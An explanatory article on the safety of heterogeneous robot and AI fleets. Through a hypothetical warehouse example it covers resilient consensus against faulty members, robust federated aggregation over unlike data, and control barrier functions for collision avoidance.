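# Safety of heterogeneous multi-agent systems: how different AI systems and robots share knowledge, model each other and adapt to change

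## Mixed fleets and what they must do to stay safe

A heterogeneous multi-agent system is a group of robots or AI programs that share a workplace or a job but differ in body, sensors, software, abilities or maker. Some teams are mixed by design. *Beyond Robustness* (Prorok, Malencia and colleagues, 2021), a survey of multi-robot systems, describes a forest search in which aircraft map large areas from above while ground vehicles take close views and retrieve targets. The team needs both abilities to do the job satisfactorily. Groups can also become mixed by accident. *When Multi-Robot Systems Meet Agentic AI* (Yan, Jia and Yang, 2026) gives the example of hospitals and office buildings, where delivery, cleaning and inspection robots may come to use the same corridors for separate tasks.

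Safety here has its usual engineering meaning, which Leveson (2026) defines in *Safety-III* as freedom from losses that stakeholders find unacceptable. Leveson distinguishes safety from reliability, which does not depend on context. A gun fires as reliably in a crowded mall as in an empty desert, but it is safe to fire only in the desert. In a mixed group, each member is part of the others' context, so a robot that passed its maker's tests in an empty hall may not be safe once a drone hovers above it.

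### A warehouse as an example

In a hypothetical warehouse, wheeled carts from two makers, A and B, carry goods along the aisles. A drone flies past the racks and scans labels, and human pickers take items off the shelves. The dispatcher, a program built on a language model, reads incoming orders and assigns tasks to the carts and the drone.

The carts, the drone and the dispatcher are agents because each senses its surroundings and chooses its own actions. Wooldridge and Jennings earlier described an agent as something that perceives an environment and acts on it in pursuit of goals. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, builds on that description by also requiring that feedback from each action shape the next one. By this definition, a conveyor belt that runs at a fixed speed is not an agent, but the dispatcher is, even though its surroundings consist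 of order lists and messages. Gradient Institute's *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), a study for the Australian government, defines agents like the dispatcher more narrowly, as software that uses a large language model to plan and execute self-directed actions towards goals that humans have specified. The pickers choose their actions too, but "agent" will mean a machine or a program throughout.

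A fleet is a group of robots or AI systems that somebody operates together. Maker A's carts alone form a uniform fleet, and adding maker B's carts, the drone and the dispatcher makes it heterogeneous. The members store and exchange knowledge through the cloud and the edge. The cloud means remote data centres, where maker A might keep its maps. The edge means computers on or near the robots, such as a server in the warehouse's back office, which answers faster and keeps working when the warehouse loses its internet connection. A cart that has to brake for a picker should not have to wait for either, so Yan and colleagues leave safety checks and low-level control on each robot, even in a team that shares almost everything else.

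A policy is the rule, usually learned, by which an agent turns what it senses into actions. Researchers often write it as π(a|s), the probability of taking action *a* in state *s*. A joint model describes what the members can do, are doing and will do together, and it may be held by one agent or shared by several. The dispatcher's joint model might list every cart's load limit, battery level and current task, while a cart's may include little more than the assumption that a stationary vehicle will stay where it is.

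### Four things the group must do

The members of a fleet must be connected, meaning that messages reach the agents that need them in time. Suppose the drone announces that it is coming down in aisle 4 to read a low label, but the back-office server that should relay the message is restarting. A cart from maker A doesn't receive the message and drives under the descending drone.

They also have to share knowledge, which can do harm even when the message arrives intact. Maker A's carts have learned over months that they can take the loading ramp at two metres per second, and the dispatcher passes this on to Maker B's carts. Those carts are taller and carry their loads higher, and the first one to take the ramp at that speed tips over. Researchers call it negative transfer when knowledge that was correct for one agent makes another perform worse.

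Robots in a mixed fleet need to predict each other because they can't announce everything they will do. Suppose a cart's model of a drone covers flying, scanning and docking, but not the emergency landing the drone makes wherever it is when its battery runs low. When that happens, the drone could land in the aisle just ahead of a cart whose plan relied on a clear floor.

Finally, the group must revise its models after a change. Here some arithmetic helps. A cart that travels at speed *v*, whose brakes act after a delay *t* and then slow it at a rate *a*, needs a distance of

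*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*)

to stop. For a maker B cart at 1.5 metres per second, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking of 1.5 metres per second squared, that comes to 0.30 + 0.75 = 1.05 metres. The dispatcher keeps a gap of 1.2 metres between carts, which is enough even if the cart in front stops dead against a fallen pallet. One night maker B sends out new software that brakes more gently, at 1.0 metre per second squared, to protect fragile goods. The stopping distance is now about 1.43 metres. Nobody changes the dispatcher's figure, and the next dead stop ends in a collision.

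Prorok and colleagues distinguish robust systems from resilient ones, which matters for this last job. A robust system withstands disturbances its designers prepared for, without changing its structure. A resilient system copes with shocks that no one modelled, often by reorganising itself. A generous gap between the carts is a robust measure and would have made up for a small loss of braking. Noticing that maker B's carts now behave differently and respacing the whole fleet requires resilience.

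### Three ways in which a group can change

In an open system, the agents, the tasks or the agents' inner workings can change while the system runs. Eck, Soh and Doshi (2023) distinguish these three forms of openness in *Decision Making in Open Multiagent Systems*, and most later work on the subject uses their scheme.

Agent openness means that the set of agents changes. For example, a cart may leave to recharge, a forklift may crush another cart, or a third maker may deliver a trial model. Saleh Abadi and Soh (2025), in *Challenges in Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Agent Systems*, separate permanent turnover from temporary absence. Even a temporary absence can cause problems, because the returning agent has missed what happened while it was away. A cart that spends two hours on the charger comes back with a map that is two hours old.

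Under task openness, the work changes instead. For example, orders for glassware may come in for the first time, or a product recall may cancel half the afternoon's jobs. OASYS, a research project on open agent systems, also counts slow drift as task openness. In slow drift, the demands of a familiar task shift until it no longer resembles the original, as might happen if parcels grew a little heavier each season.

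In the third form, an agent's goals, preferences or abilities change while the lists of agents and tasks stay the same. Eck and colleagues call this type openness; Saleh Abadi, Soh and colleagues (2026), in *PLATO*, call it frame openness. Damage can cause it, as when a robot loses the use of a sensor, and so can learning. Maker B's silent software update is another example. The carts keep their bodies, names and network addresses, so the dispatcher's list shows the same members on Tuesday as on Monday. Yet Saleh Abadi and Soh argue that a change of capability in effect alters an agent's functional identity and resembles the replacement of one agent by another. On that view, the update was like replacing several carts overnight, with no departure or arrival to record. Unless maker B announces the update, the rest of the fleet can learn of it only from how the carts now drive.

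Researchers are also most likely to postpone studying this form of change. *PLATO* presents a learning method for teams in which both agents and tasks come and go. It reports that earlier work has paid the most attention to agents entering and leaving, and it leaves changes inside the agents for future work.

### Why safe members can make an unsafe group

In the warehouse before the update, all the carts' brakes work. Maker A's carts stop for any person within two metres and never overtake one another. Maker B's carts, whether moving or parked, report any person near them by radio, and the other maker B carts stop when they receive the report. A maker B cart may therefore pass a stationary vehicle at normal speed if that vehicle has not reported anyone. Either rule keeps people safe in a hall where all the carts come from the same maker.

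In a mixed fleet, a maker A cart stops because a picker is about to cross in front of it. Its load hides the picker from the maker B cart behind, and it sends no radio report because maker A never needed one. The maker B cart detects a stationary vehicle, receives no report and pulls out to pass. The picker steps into its path half a metre ahead. The cart needs 1.05 metres to stop, so it cannot stop in time, even though no part has failed and neither cart has broken its rule.

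Maker B's rule seems to have been safe only on the assumption that every vehicle reports the people near it. The difficulty is that a claim that an agent is safe alone nearly always depends on assumptions about its neighbours, and in a uniform fleet these hold so regularly that nobody has reason to write them down.

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, gives a formal version for the case in which a danger arises from pooled abilities. Write cl(*S*) for everything that an agent can reach from a set of abilities *S*. Let *u*₁ be the ability to unlock the gate to the pickers' zone, *u*₂ the ability to drive through an open gate, and *f* the forbidden outcome, a vehicle among the pickers. The dispatcher has *u*₁ and the cart has *u*₂. A single rule connects them: whoever has both *u*₁ and *u*₂ can reach *f*. Then

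cl({*u*₁}) = {*u*₁},  cl({*u*₂}) = {*u*₂},  but cl({*u*₁, *u*₂}) = {*u*₁, *u*₂, *f*}.

If every step in the warehouse had only one precondition, two agents together could reach only what one or the other could reach alone, so checking each agent separately would be enough. If even one step has two preconditions, this is no longer guaranteed.

Spera, who works at a company and has a provisional patent on the method, concedes that the counterexample is not new mathematically, since logicians and security engineers have known the pattern for decades. His evidence that it matters in practice is that 42.6 per cent of 900 recorded tool-use sequences from public benchmarks for language-model agents contained a step with joint preconditions. That count includes harmless steps as well as dangerous ones and involves no robots, so it supports the claim that such steps are common but does not show how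 often they cause harm. The model also ignores time and place, so it would detect the hazard in the gate example but miss the overtaking cart, which was dangerous because of where the picker was standing.

Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, reach the same conclusion for agents that write and run programs, as the dispatcher may well do. They call an agent safe in isolation if, run by itself, it never requests a dangerous program on any input, and they hold that such agents can still behave unsafely as a group. They also doubt that anyone can establish in general that an agent is safe in isolation, because no algorithm can decide correctly, for every such agent, whether it will run a dangerous program. With limits on memory and running time, the problem becomes solvable in principle but can remain intractable. This general result does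 not rule out a proof that one simple cart is safe.

Gradient Institute's *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) states that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents." *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that those who deploy such systems test for behaviour that emerges from interaction, even when every agent has passed its own evaluation. In the warehouse, that would mean running carts from both makers in one aisle, with a dummy in place of the human picker, before the first shift.

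### What passes between the agents

Yan and colleagues trace how robots have come to share more kinds of information. Early teams exchanged commitments about who would do what. Later teams also shared maps, and cloud projects such as RoboEarth added a common store of maps, object models and task recipes, which list the steps for a job like fetching a box. Robots later contributed data (recordings of what they sensed and did) and updates to learned models. An operator can also copy a whole policy from one machine to another.

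Each kind of shared knowledge in this series is harder for a person to check than the one before. A warehouse manager can look at a map and see that it shows an aisle as clear when a pallet now blocks it. Anyone reading a recipe that begins "grip the box from both sides" can tell that it needs two grippers. But a learned policy is typically a long list of numbers, and a person can't tell by looking at them that they suit a low cart and would tip a tall one. Shared learning also takes time. Yan and colleagues note that it usually improves a fleet only after someone has gathered the data, trained a model and sent it out, so it does little for a team that needs to know what one of its members found out a minute ago.

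In federated learning, machines train one model together by sharing model updates instead of raw data. A server sends the current model to every participant. Each participant trains it further on its own recordings and returns only the changed parameters. The server averages these, usually giving more weight to participants with more data, and sends out the new model for another round. If participant *k* has *n*ₖ examples out of *n* in all and returns the parameters *w*ₖ, the new model is *w* = Σ (*n*ₖ/*n*) *w*ₖ. In the warehouse, neither maker has to give its rival any footage of customers' goods or of the pickers. But averaging can produce a model that is wrong for some carts. In a simplified example, the model is a single number, the stopping distance on a wet floor. Maker A's carts average 1.8 metres over 600 stops, and maker B's average 1.4 metres over 200. The combined average is (600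 × 1.8 + 200 × 1.4)/800 = 1.7 metres, which is ten centimetres too short for every cart that maker A has built. Real models have far more parameters and can learn to tell the two kinds of cart apart if the data record which kind each example came from. The server also never sees the recordings, so it cannot check a suspicious update against them.

### What different kinds of evidence can answer

Checking whether a mixed fleet is safe requires several methods. Proofs can establish whether a property holds in every case that their assumptions allow. For example, they can establish whether the carts will agree on a position even if one of them sends false values, or whether a control barrier function, a function of the system's state that a controller keeps from turning negative, will prevent collisions. Engineers need measurements to check whether a given warehouse meets those assumptions.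 They can use safety arguments, some of them in the form of machine-readable certificates, to decide whether two particular vehicles may share an aisle now, given what maker B's cart guarantees and what it requires of its neighbours.

Simulations show how often something goes wrong over thousands of runs, more than anyone could stage with real machines, but the results hold only as far as the simulated carts resemble the real ones. Trials with physical robots test that resemblance in conditions such as wet floors and radio gaps, though usually with few machines and for a short time. Experiments with language-model agents can show what programs like the dispatcher do when another agent passes them an error, but only for the models tested. Expert judgement, in reports, standards and laws, covers what nobody has yet measured and sets out what informed people would require in the meantime.

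Only field records show what has happened in actual use. They can show that a kind of accident is possible and sometimes how it happened. They are much weaker as proof of safety because, as Leveson argues, past success is evidence only for the conditions already encountered. A year without injuries in the warehouse would cover that year's carts, software and floor plan, but not maker B's next update.

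## Proofs about reaching agreement when members fail, lie or leave

Suppose a pallet has fallen in aisle 4 of the warehouse, and each nearby cart has its own estimate of the pallet's distance down the aisle in metres. The carts have to agree on one figure before they can plan a way round it together. Control engineers call this the consensus problem. The dispatcher could announce a figure, but then every cart would depend on the dispatcher. Much of the theory therefore concerns methods in which each agent uses only the messages it receives directly from other agents, called its neighbours.

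The standard method is repeated averaging. Agent *i* holds a number *x*ᵢ and at every step replaces it with a weighted average of its own number and its neighbours':

*x*ᵢ(*t*+1) = Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ *x*ⱼ(*t*)

The weights add up to 1, and each must stay above a fixed positive constant. An agent with four neighbours can give its own number and each of theirs a weight of one fifth. If the links do not change, the numbers approach a common value as long as at least one agent's information can reach all the others, directly or through intermediaries.

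One member can ruin this by never changing its number, as LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013) explain in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*. Suppose three carts share their estimates of the pallet's position and weight all three equally. Two of them put it at 11 metres, and the third has a frozen sensor that always reads 100. After one step the two working carts hold (11 + 11 + 100)/3 = 40.7. Each further step closes a third of their gap to 100, so after ten steps they agree that the pallet is at 98.5 metres, far beyond the end of the aisle.

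LeBlanc and colleagues call a faulty member malicious if it sends the same wrong value to all its neighbours, and Byzantine if it can also send different values to different neighbours. The cart with the frozen sensor counts as malicious, even though nobody intended harm. A faulty cart that broadcasts by radio can be malicious but not Byzantine, because everyone in range hears the same message, whereas one that sends separate messages through a server can be either.

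### Discarding the extremes

LeBlanc and colleagues propose a small change to the averaging rule, which they call W-MSR (Weighted-Mean-Subsequence-Reduced). The designer first fixes a number *F*, the most faulty neighbours that any agent should have to withstand. At every step each honest agent then does the following:

1. It collects its neighbours' values and sorts them.
2. It discards the *F* largest of the values above its own, or all of them if there are fewer than *F*. It does the same with the smallest values below its own.
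3. It averages the remaining values with its own.

For example, suppose a cart with *F* = 1 has the value 11, and its neighbours report 10, 12, 13 and 100. It discards 100 and 10, then averages 11, 12 and 13 to get 12, whereas the average of all five numbers is 29.2. This procedure doesn't identify the faulty neighbour, and it discards the valid 10 as well as the faulty 100.

If an agent has at most *F* faulty neighbours, its new value always lies between the lowest and highest values that honest agents held one step earlier. Suppose a number above every honest value survived the filter. The agent would then have discarded *F* others at least as large, so *F* + 1 neighbours would have sent numbers above every honest value. All of them would be faulty, which contradicts the limit of *F*.

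LeBlanc and colleagues call this property the safety condition and say it matters where the whole range of honest starting values is known to be safe. This is true of a pallet's position, which has one true value that working sensors report roughly correctly. It is not true of quantities that should differ between members, such as the two makers' stopping distances, where a value within the honest range can still be too short for every cart from maker A.

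### How many links the filter needs

Staying within the honest range does not guarantee agreement, because groups of honest agents can discard each other's values. LeBlanc and colleagues give an example with eight agents and *F* = 2 that fits the warehouse. Four carts from maker A all hear one another, as do four from maker B, and each cart also hears exactly two carts of the other make. Maker A's carts start at 10 metres and maker B's at 12. Every cart discards the values from its two neighbours of the other make as extremes, so no cart's value ever changes, even though none of the carts is faulty.

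This network is well connected by the usual measure, since cutting it in two would require removing five carts. That is 2*F* + 1, which is enough for older methods in which agents know the independent routes between them. W-MSR doesn't need that knowledge and takes very little computation, but it requires more direct links. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control Systems* (2022) describes this stronger condition as the trade-off for keeping the computation low.

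The condition is called *r*-robustness. It requires that, for any two groups with no members in common, at least one group contains a member with *r* or more neighbours outside its own group. In the example above, no cart has more than two neighbours of the other make, so the network is not 3-robust. *r-Robustness and (r,s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs* (2017) states that W-MSR is guaranteed to bring the honest members to agreement if the network is (2*F* + 1)-robust and each honest member has at most *F* malicious neighbours. The same level of robustness suffices if the whole network contains at most *F* Byzantine members and no other faulty ones.

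LeBlanc and colleagues also showed that, in a network with at most *F* malicious members in all, W-MSR works if and only if the network is (*F* + 1, *F* + 1)-robust. For any two separate groups, either every member of one group must have at least *F* + 1 neighbours outside it, or at least *F* + 1 members across the two groups must have that many neighbours outside their own group. The number of such members matters because the faulty members may be the ones that link the groups. In one of their example networks, which is 3-robust, only one member in each of two groups has three neighbours outside its group. If those two members are faulty and hold their values constant, the others never reach agreement under W-MSR with *F* = 2.

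The proof starts from the assumption that the honest members' highest and lowest values settle at two different levels. The members near the top level form one group and those near the bottom form the other. By the robustness condition, at least one honest member of these groups receives *F* + 1 values from outside its own group. It can discard at most *F* of them, so at least one remains and moves the member's own value towards the middle, which takes the member out of its group. Repeating this step leaves one group with no honest members, so the two levels cannot be different.

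Tekriwal, Tachna-Fram and colleagues (2022), in *Formally verified asymptotic consensus in robust networks*, rebuilt this proof in Coq, software that checks every logical step. They filled in missing steps and corrected an imprecision in the theorem's statement. Their verified version covers networks with fixed links and malicious members, but not Byzantine ones. Like the original, it guarantees agreement only in the long run, with no deadline, whereas a cart may have two seconds before it reaches the pallet.

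Checking whether a fleet meets the condition is hard. Twenty carts can form about 1.7 billion pairs of separate groups, and *Resilient Consensus via Voronoi Communication Graphs* (2022) notes that the check is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast for every network. Two later papers try to avoid the check. *Distributed Resilience-Aware Control in Multi-Robot Networks* (2025) replaces it with a condition on the smallest number of neighbours that any normal robot has, which takes much less computation. *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness* (2025) deals with networks that reach the highest possible robustness with the fewest links.

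According to *Toward Resilient Monitoring and Control of Distributed Cyber Physical Systems*, a set of slides on this theory, an (*r*, *s*)-robust network stays so when new members join if each has at least *r* + *s* − 1 links to existing ones. Three links are enough when the fleet must withstand one malicious cart. A departure takes at most one neighbour from each remaining member, so an *r*-robust network stays at least (*r* − 1)-robust after one departure, but a fleet that only just met the condition may then fail it.

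### When members keep coming and going

The theorems above assume a fixed list of members. LeBlanc and colleagues prove sufficient conditions for networks whose links change over time, but the agents stay the same. Hendrickx and Martin (2017), in *Open Multi-Agent Systems*, study groups that agents join and leave. Such groups cannot converge in the ordinary sense, because each newcomer arrives with its own value and introduces new disagreement. The usual mathematics also assumes that the list of numbers describing the group has a constant length, but that length changes with the size of the group.

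Hendrickx and Martin therefore track how far apart the members are on average, using *V*, the expected variance (average squared distance from the mean) of the current members' values. Their basic model has *n* members. At each step, with probability *p*, a newcomer replaces a randomly chosen member. Otherwise two random members both adopt the average of their values, a step known as gossip. Newcomers' values have variance σ².

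In a large group, *V* settles where the two kinds of event balance. A gossip step lowers it by *V*/*n*, and a replacement changes it by about (σ² − *V*)/*n*. Setting (1 − *p*)*V* equal to *p*(σ² − *V*) gives

*V* = *p*σ².

If one event in twenty is a replacement, 5 per cent of the newcomers' variance remains permanently. Typical distances depend on the square root of the variance, so if newcomers' estimates of the pallet's position typically err by 50 centimetres, the carts in a fleet of 25 will go on differing from their common average by about 11 centimetres.

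Turnover reduces accuracy more than one might expect. Hendrickx and Martin also consider a group that only grows, with an average of five gossip steps between arrivals, and find that its variance approaches σ²/6. If all the members had arrived before gossip began, the same number of steps would have reduced the variance to about one twenty-fifth of that. The variance does approach zero if gossip becomes ever more frequent relative to arrivals as the group grows, so an engineer can make up for high turnover with more communication.

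Values from departed members can also continue to affect the group's average. In the replacement model, each replacement multiplies the expected error in that average by 1 − 1/*n*, provided that newcomers are right on average. If a cart that has since been scrapped left the average of 25 carts wrong by a metre, the expected error after 25 replacements is about 36 centimetres. In *Evolution of Descriptors in Open Multi-Agent Systems for Gossip Interactions and Beyond*, Monnoyer de Galland, Martin and colleagues (2020) extend the analysis to continuous time and to arrivals and departures that happen separately. They point out that algorithms for such systems may have to remove outdated information, and that an approximate answer that stays usable as members change may be better than an exact one that needs a fixed membership.

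Both analyses assume that all members are honest and that any two can meet. Their results are also averages over many possible histories, so the disagreement in a particular fleet at a particular moment can be much larger than *p*σ².

### Combining updates from unlike members

A similar problem arises in federated learning, with far longer lists of numbers. A server that takes the plain average of its participants' updates is as vulnerable as the carts were to the frozen sensor, because one extreme update can move the average anywhere. Researchers have designed rules that resist outliers. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each parameter separately. The trimmed mean drops a set number of the highest and lowest values of each parameter and averages the rest, much as W-MSR does. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. Krum selects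 the update closest to its nearest neighbours. Centred clipping starts from a guess at the average and limits how far any single update can move it.

These rules work well when all honest participants have similar data. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) shows how several of them fail when the data differ. In its simplest example, about half the participants hold the value +1 and the rest hold −1. The true average is close to 0, but Krum and both medians return +1 or −1 because they pick one participant's value to represent the group, and no participant holds a value near the average.

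The same thing happened when Karimireddy and colleagues trained a model to recognise handwritten digits on 20 machines, none of them faulty. They made some digits much rarer than others. When each machine held a similar mix of digits, every rule reached an accuracy of about 98 per cent or more. When the machines held different digits, plain averaging and centred clipping still reached almost 99 per cent, but Krum fell to 90, the geometric median to 83 and the coordinate-wise median to 80. The models trained with these three weaker rules had in effect learned only the two or three most common digits. In a warehouse, the rare digits would correspond to data from unusual carts, which the other carts cannot supply.

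### Why an odd robot can look like a faulty one

Better rules can repair some of these failures, but Karimireddy and colleagues prove that part of the error is unavoidable. Let δ be the share of faulty members. Let ζ² measure how much the honest members differ, as the average squared distance between each one's gradient and their mean gradient. A gradient gives the direction and size of the change in the model that affects a member's error most steeply. At the best model for the honest members as a group, their mean gradient is zero, so its size shows how far a given model is from the best. For every learning method, there are cases in which the squared size of this gradient stays at or above a constant times

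δζ².

The proof compares two situations in which the server receives identical reports. Suppose ten carts report their stopping distance on a wet floor, and the model is a single number. Nine carts report 1.4 metres and the tenth reports 2.4. In the first situation, all ten are honest and the tenth is heavier, so the correct average is 1.5 metres. In the second, the tenth cart has a broken sensor, and the correct average of the honest carts is 1.4 metres. Because the reports are the same, the server must give the same answer in both situations, and that answer will be wrong by at least 5 centimetres in one of them.

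The general formula follows from the same comparison. If a small share δ of the members differs from the rest by *D*, the correct averages in the two situations are δ*D* apart. When everyone is honest, the variance ζ² is about δ*D*², so the squared gap, δ²*D*², is about δζ². Doubling the share of faulty members doubles this squared error, and doubling the differences between honest members quadruples it. More training does not help, because the two situations would still produce identical reports.

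This is the central difficulty for a mixed fleet. An odd report usually indicates a fault in a uniform fleet, but some members of a mixed fleet give odd reports that are correct. The bound rises with the same differences that make the fleet useful. It may also understate the danger, because it applies to the error averaged over all honest members. A server that chooses the midpoint, 1.45 metres, is within 5 centimetres of the right average in both situations. But if the tenth cart is honest and uses that figure, it will overshoot by 95 centimetres. Adopting the longest reported distance would protect that cart, but a single faulty report of 100 metres would then bring the whole fleet to a standstill.

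### Ways of reducing the error

Karimireddy and colleagues propose bucketing. The server shuffles the updates, averages them in small random groups and then applies a robust rule to the averages. These averages differ less from one another than the original updates do, so a median is less likely to ignore a minority. With groups of two, the accuracy of the coordinate-wise median in the test without faulty members rose from 80 to almost 96 per cent. In theory, suitable bucketing reduces the error of several rules to order δζ², the best the bound allows.

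*Fixing by Mixing* (2023) argues that random grouping gives no worst-case guarantee. A shuffle can leave the groups as different as the members were and put every faulty member in a different group. With 25 members, five of them faulty, pairing could spoil five of 13 groups and raise the faulty share from 20 to 38 per cent. The paper's own method, nearest-neighbour mixing, first replaces each update with the average of those closest to it. In the paper's tests, this method estimated the true average more accurately than bucketing.

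Another solution is to use a model large enough to fit every honest member's data at once. Karimireddy and colleagues show that their method can then approach the best model despite some faulty members, provided the differences between honest members shrink fast enough during training. By the end, the honest members' data give no reason to change the model further, so a faulty update that would still change it stands out. The result assumes that such a model exists and that the data include what makes the carts differ.

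Engineers can also group similar members and combine updates only within each group. Karimireddy and colleagues mention earlier outlier-resistant methods for clustering participants. Grouping reduces ζ², since carts from one maker differ less than carts from two, but it can increase δ. Suppose a fleet has six carts from maker A and two from maker B, and one of maker B's carts is faulty. The faulty share is one eighth of the whole fleet but half of maker B's group, so the working cart in that group cannot outvote the faulty one. A trial robot from a third maker would form a group of one, with no other member's data to check its reports against.

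The two-situation proof assumes that the server has only the members' own reports, but a warehouse can gather other evidence. Somebody could wet a stretch of floor and measure how far the tenth cart slides, which would settle the question in a few minutes. This test is probably the most dependable remedy for a fleet with only a few unusual members, though it takes time and would need repeating after every update that might change the brakes.

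### Assumptions that real fleets break

All these guarantees hold only if the number of faulty members stays within a limit. If two of the cart's four neighbours are faulty and report 90 and 100 instead of 13 and 100, the filter with *F* = 1 removes only the 100, and the cart moves from 11 to 37.7 metres. Prorok and colleagues list known adversaries and over-provisioning among the demanding requirements of robust design, and they consider such conditions idealistic. Mixed fleets add a further problem because members of one make tend to fail together. A bad update from maker B can make all its carts faulty in one night, so *F* may have to be as large as the biggest group that shares software. But with a larger *F*, each agent discards more good values and needs more links.

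The limit is also meaningful only if each agent knows who sent each message. W-MSR counts values, so a faulty program that can send messages under three names has the weight of three faulty members. An intruder who can imitate maker A's carts can place false updates in maker A's group. *Resilient Quantized Consensus in Multi-Hop Relay Networks* (2025) mentions methods that rely on external authentication, in which something outside the agreement process verifies each sender's identity. In a mixed fleet, the makers would first have to agree on who issues and withdraws these identities.

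Finally, a fleet may be too small or too scattered to have enough links. Even if everyone hears everyone, a fleet needs at least 4*F* + 1 members to be (2*F* + 1)-robust, which means five members to tolerate one faulty one and nine to tolerate two. With fewer, one could split it into two groups in which nobody has more than 2*F* neighbours on the other side. Metal racks block radio signals, and carts drive out of range or go off to charge, so a network that meets the condition at one time may fail it later. *Resilient Quantized Consensus in Multi-Hop Relay Networks* lets members relay messages over several hops, so that each can hear from more of the others, and proves exact conditions for agreement on whole numbers when some members are malicious or Byzantine. *Probabilistically Resilient Multi-Robot Informative Path Planning* (2022) treats the links as uncertain and chooses positions for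 the robots where a sufficiently robust network is most likely. Carts may need to be elsewhere to deliver their goods.

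## Proofs and simulations of collision avoidance when a new kind of robot joins

Once the carts agree on where the pallet is, each still has to get round it without hitting anything. Engineers often use a safety filter for this, a layer between a robot's planner and its motors that changes planned actions only as much as needed to keep the robot out of danger. The filter relies on figures such as each robot's braking strength. Engineers usually fix these figures when they design the fleet, so a new kind of robot may not match any of them.

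### How a safety filter works

A control barrier function, *h*, turns the state of the system (positions and speeds) into one number, which is zero or more in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. Checking its sign would not be enough, because a cart that is still safe may already be going too fast to stop. The filter therefore limits how quickly *h* may fall:

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*

Here α is a positive constant. *h* may fall quickly while it is large, only slowly near zero, and not at all at zero, so a system that starts safe stays safe. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, a 2016 paper that helped establish the method, also covers barriers that grow without limit as the system nears the edge of the safe region. Such a barrier stays finite for any finite time, so the system never reaches the edge.

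At each moment the planner proposes an action *u*₀, and the filter picks the permitted action *u* with the smallest squared difference ‖*u* − *u*₀‖². *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) gives the filter in this form, known as a quadratic program, which a computer can solve in milliseconds. For example, suppose a cart can change speed instantly, *h* is its distance in metres from the margin around the pallet, and α is 1 per second. The cart's speed in metres per second may then not exceed *h*. The filter leaves a planned speed of 1.5 m/s unchanged when the cart is two metres from the margin, but cuts it to 1 m/s when the cart is one metre away.

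The proof holds only if the robot always has at least one action that meets the condition. A new robot with weaker brakes may not always have such an action.

### The braking barrier

Real vehicles cannot change speed instantly, so the barrier has to allow for braking. Let *d* be the distance between a robot and some object, and *D* the distance it must keep. Let **n** be the direction from the object to the robot, as an arrow of length one, and Δ**v** the robot's velocity relative to the object. The two approach each other at a speed of −**n**·Δ**v**. If braking reduces this speed at a rate *A*, the approach ends after (**n**·Δ**v**)²/(2*A*) metres, which must be no more than *d* − *D*. Taking square roots gives the condition *h* ≥ 0, with

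*h* = √(2*A*(*d* − *D*)) + **n**·Δ**v**

The barrier *h* is the highest approach speed from which the robot can still stop in time, minus its actual approach speed. *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (Wang, Ames and Egerstedt, 2016) derived this barrier for robots with different acceleration limits.

Suppose a drone is flying straight at a fixed forbidden zone and is 2 metres from the keep-out margin. If it brakes at 4 m/s², it can approach at up to √(2 × 4 × 2) = 4 m/s and still stop in time. A heavier drone that brakes at 2 m/s² can approach at only 2.8 m/s. It would need 4²/(2 × 2) = 4 metres to stop from 4 m/s, so it would cross the margin at 2.8 m/s. The certificate, the proof that the filter can keep *h* from turning negative, therefore holds for the lighter drone but not for the heavier one.

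A filter with the wrong braking figure may give no warning until it is too late. Wang and colleagues replace α*h* in the condition with γ*h*³, where a larger γ lets the robot brake later. For a straight approach at speed *s*, the filter then requires braking of at least

*As*/√(2*A*(*d* − *D*)) − γ*h*³.

Suppose the heavier drone flies at 3 m/s, its filter uses the lighter drone's braking limit of 4 m/s², and γ = 1. Two metres from the margin, *h* is 1 and the required braking is 3 − 1 = 2 m/s², which the heavier drone can just manage. The filter finds a solution and *h* is positive, but the drone needs 2.25 metres to stop, so it will enter the zone unless it can swerve round it.

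When two robots approach each other, both can brake, so *A* is the sum of their acceleration limits. Wang and colleagues divide the work of avoiding a collision in proportion to those limits. They tested the method with three small robots and a larger one with a quarter of their acceleration limit. As the robots swapped places across a rectangle, the small ones turned aside while the large one kept going. A motion-capture system supplied the positions, so the trial did not test the robots' own sensing. *Safe, Remote-Access Swarm Robotics Research on the Robotarium* (2016) reports that the Robotarium, a laboratory whose robots outside researchers control remotely, also runs similar barriers beneath its users' programs.

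A robot often won't know a newcomer's limit. Wang and colleagues prove that it can use an estimate, provided the estimate is no higher than the true value. Their robots start with the lowest limit in the fleet and raise it when they see a neighbour accelerate harder. This rule never lowers an estimate, so if neighbours have seen maker B's carts brake at 1.5 m/s² and an update then reduces the carts' limit to 1.0, the neighbours will go on using 1.5.

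### Finding the rules for an unlisted robot or load

Even a correct braking figure doesn't help if the filter lacks the rule that uses it. *Ontology-Compiled Control Barrier Functions for Heterogeneous Robot Teams* (Wu, Ghoreishi and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems with a method called OntoCBF. An ontology is a formal list of classes and relations from which a program can draw conclusions. In the paper's warehouse ontology, for example, a LightDrone is a Drone and every Drone is Aerial.

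It also contains six distance rules. Robots must keep at least 0.3 metres from each other and 0.5 metres from people, and aerial robots must keep at least 1 metre from people. Ground robots must stay at least 1 metre from the centre of restricted zones, but aerial robots may cross them. Loads must stay at least 0.8 metres from people, or 2 metres if they are hazardous.

Suppose a LightDrone picks up a container of chemicals. No rule mentions LightDrones or chemicals, but the ontology lists Chemical as a hazardous payload and defines a HazardCarrier as any robot carrying a hazardous payload. The program therefore classifies the drone as a HazardCarrier and applies the 2-metre rule, measured from the container, to anyone nearby. When the drone puts the container down, the rule no longer applies.

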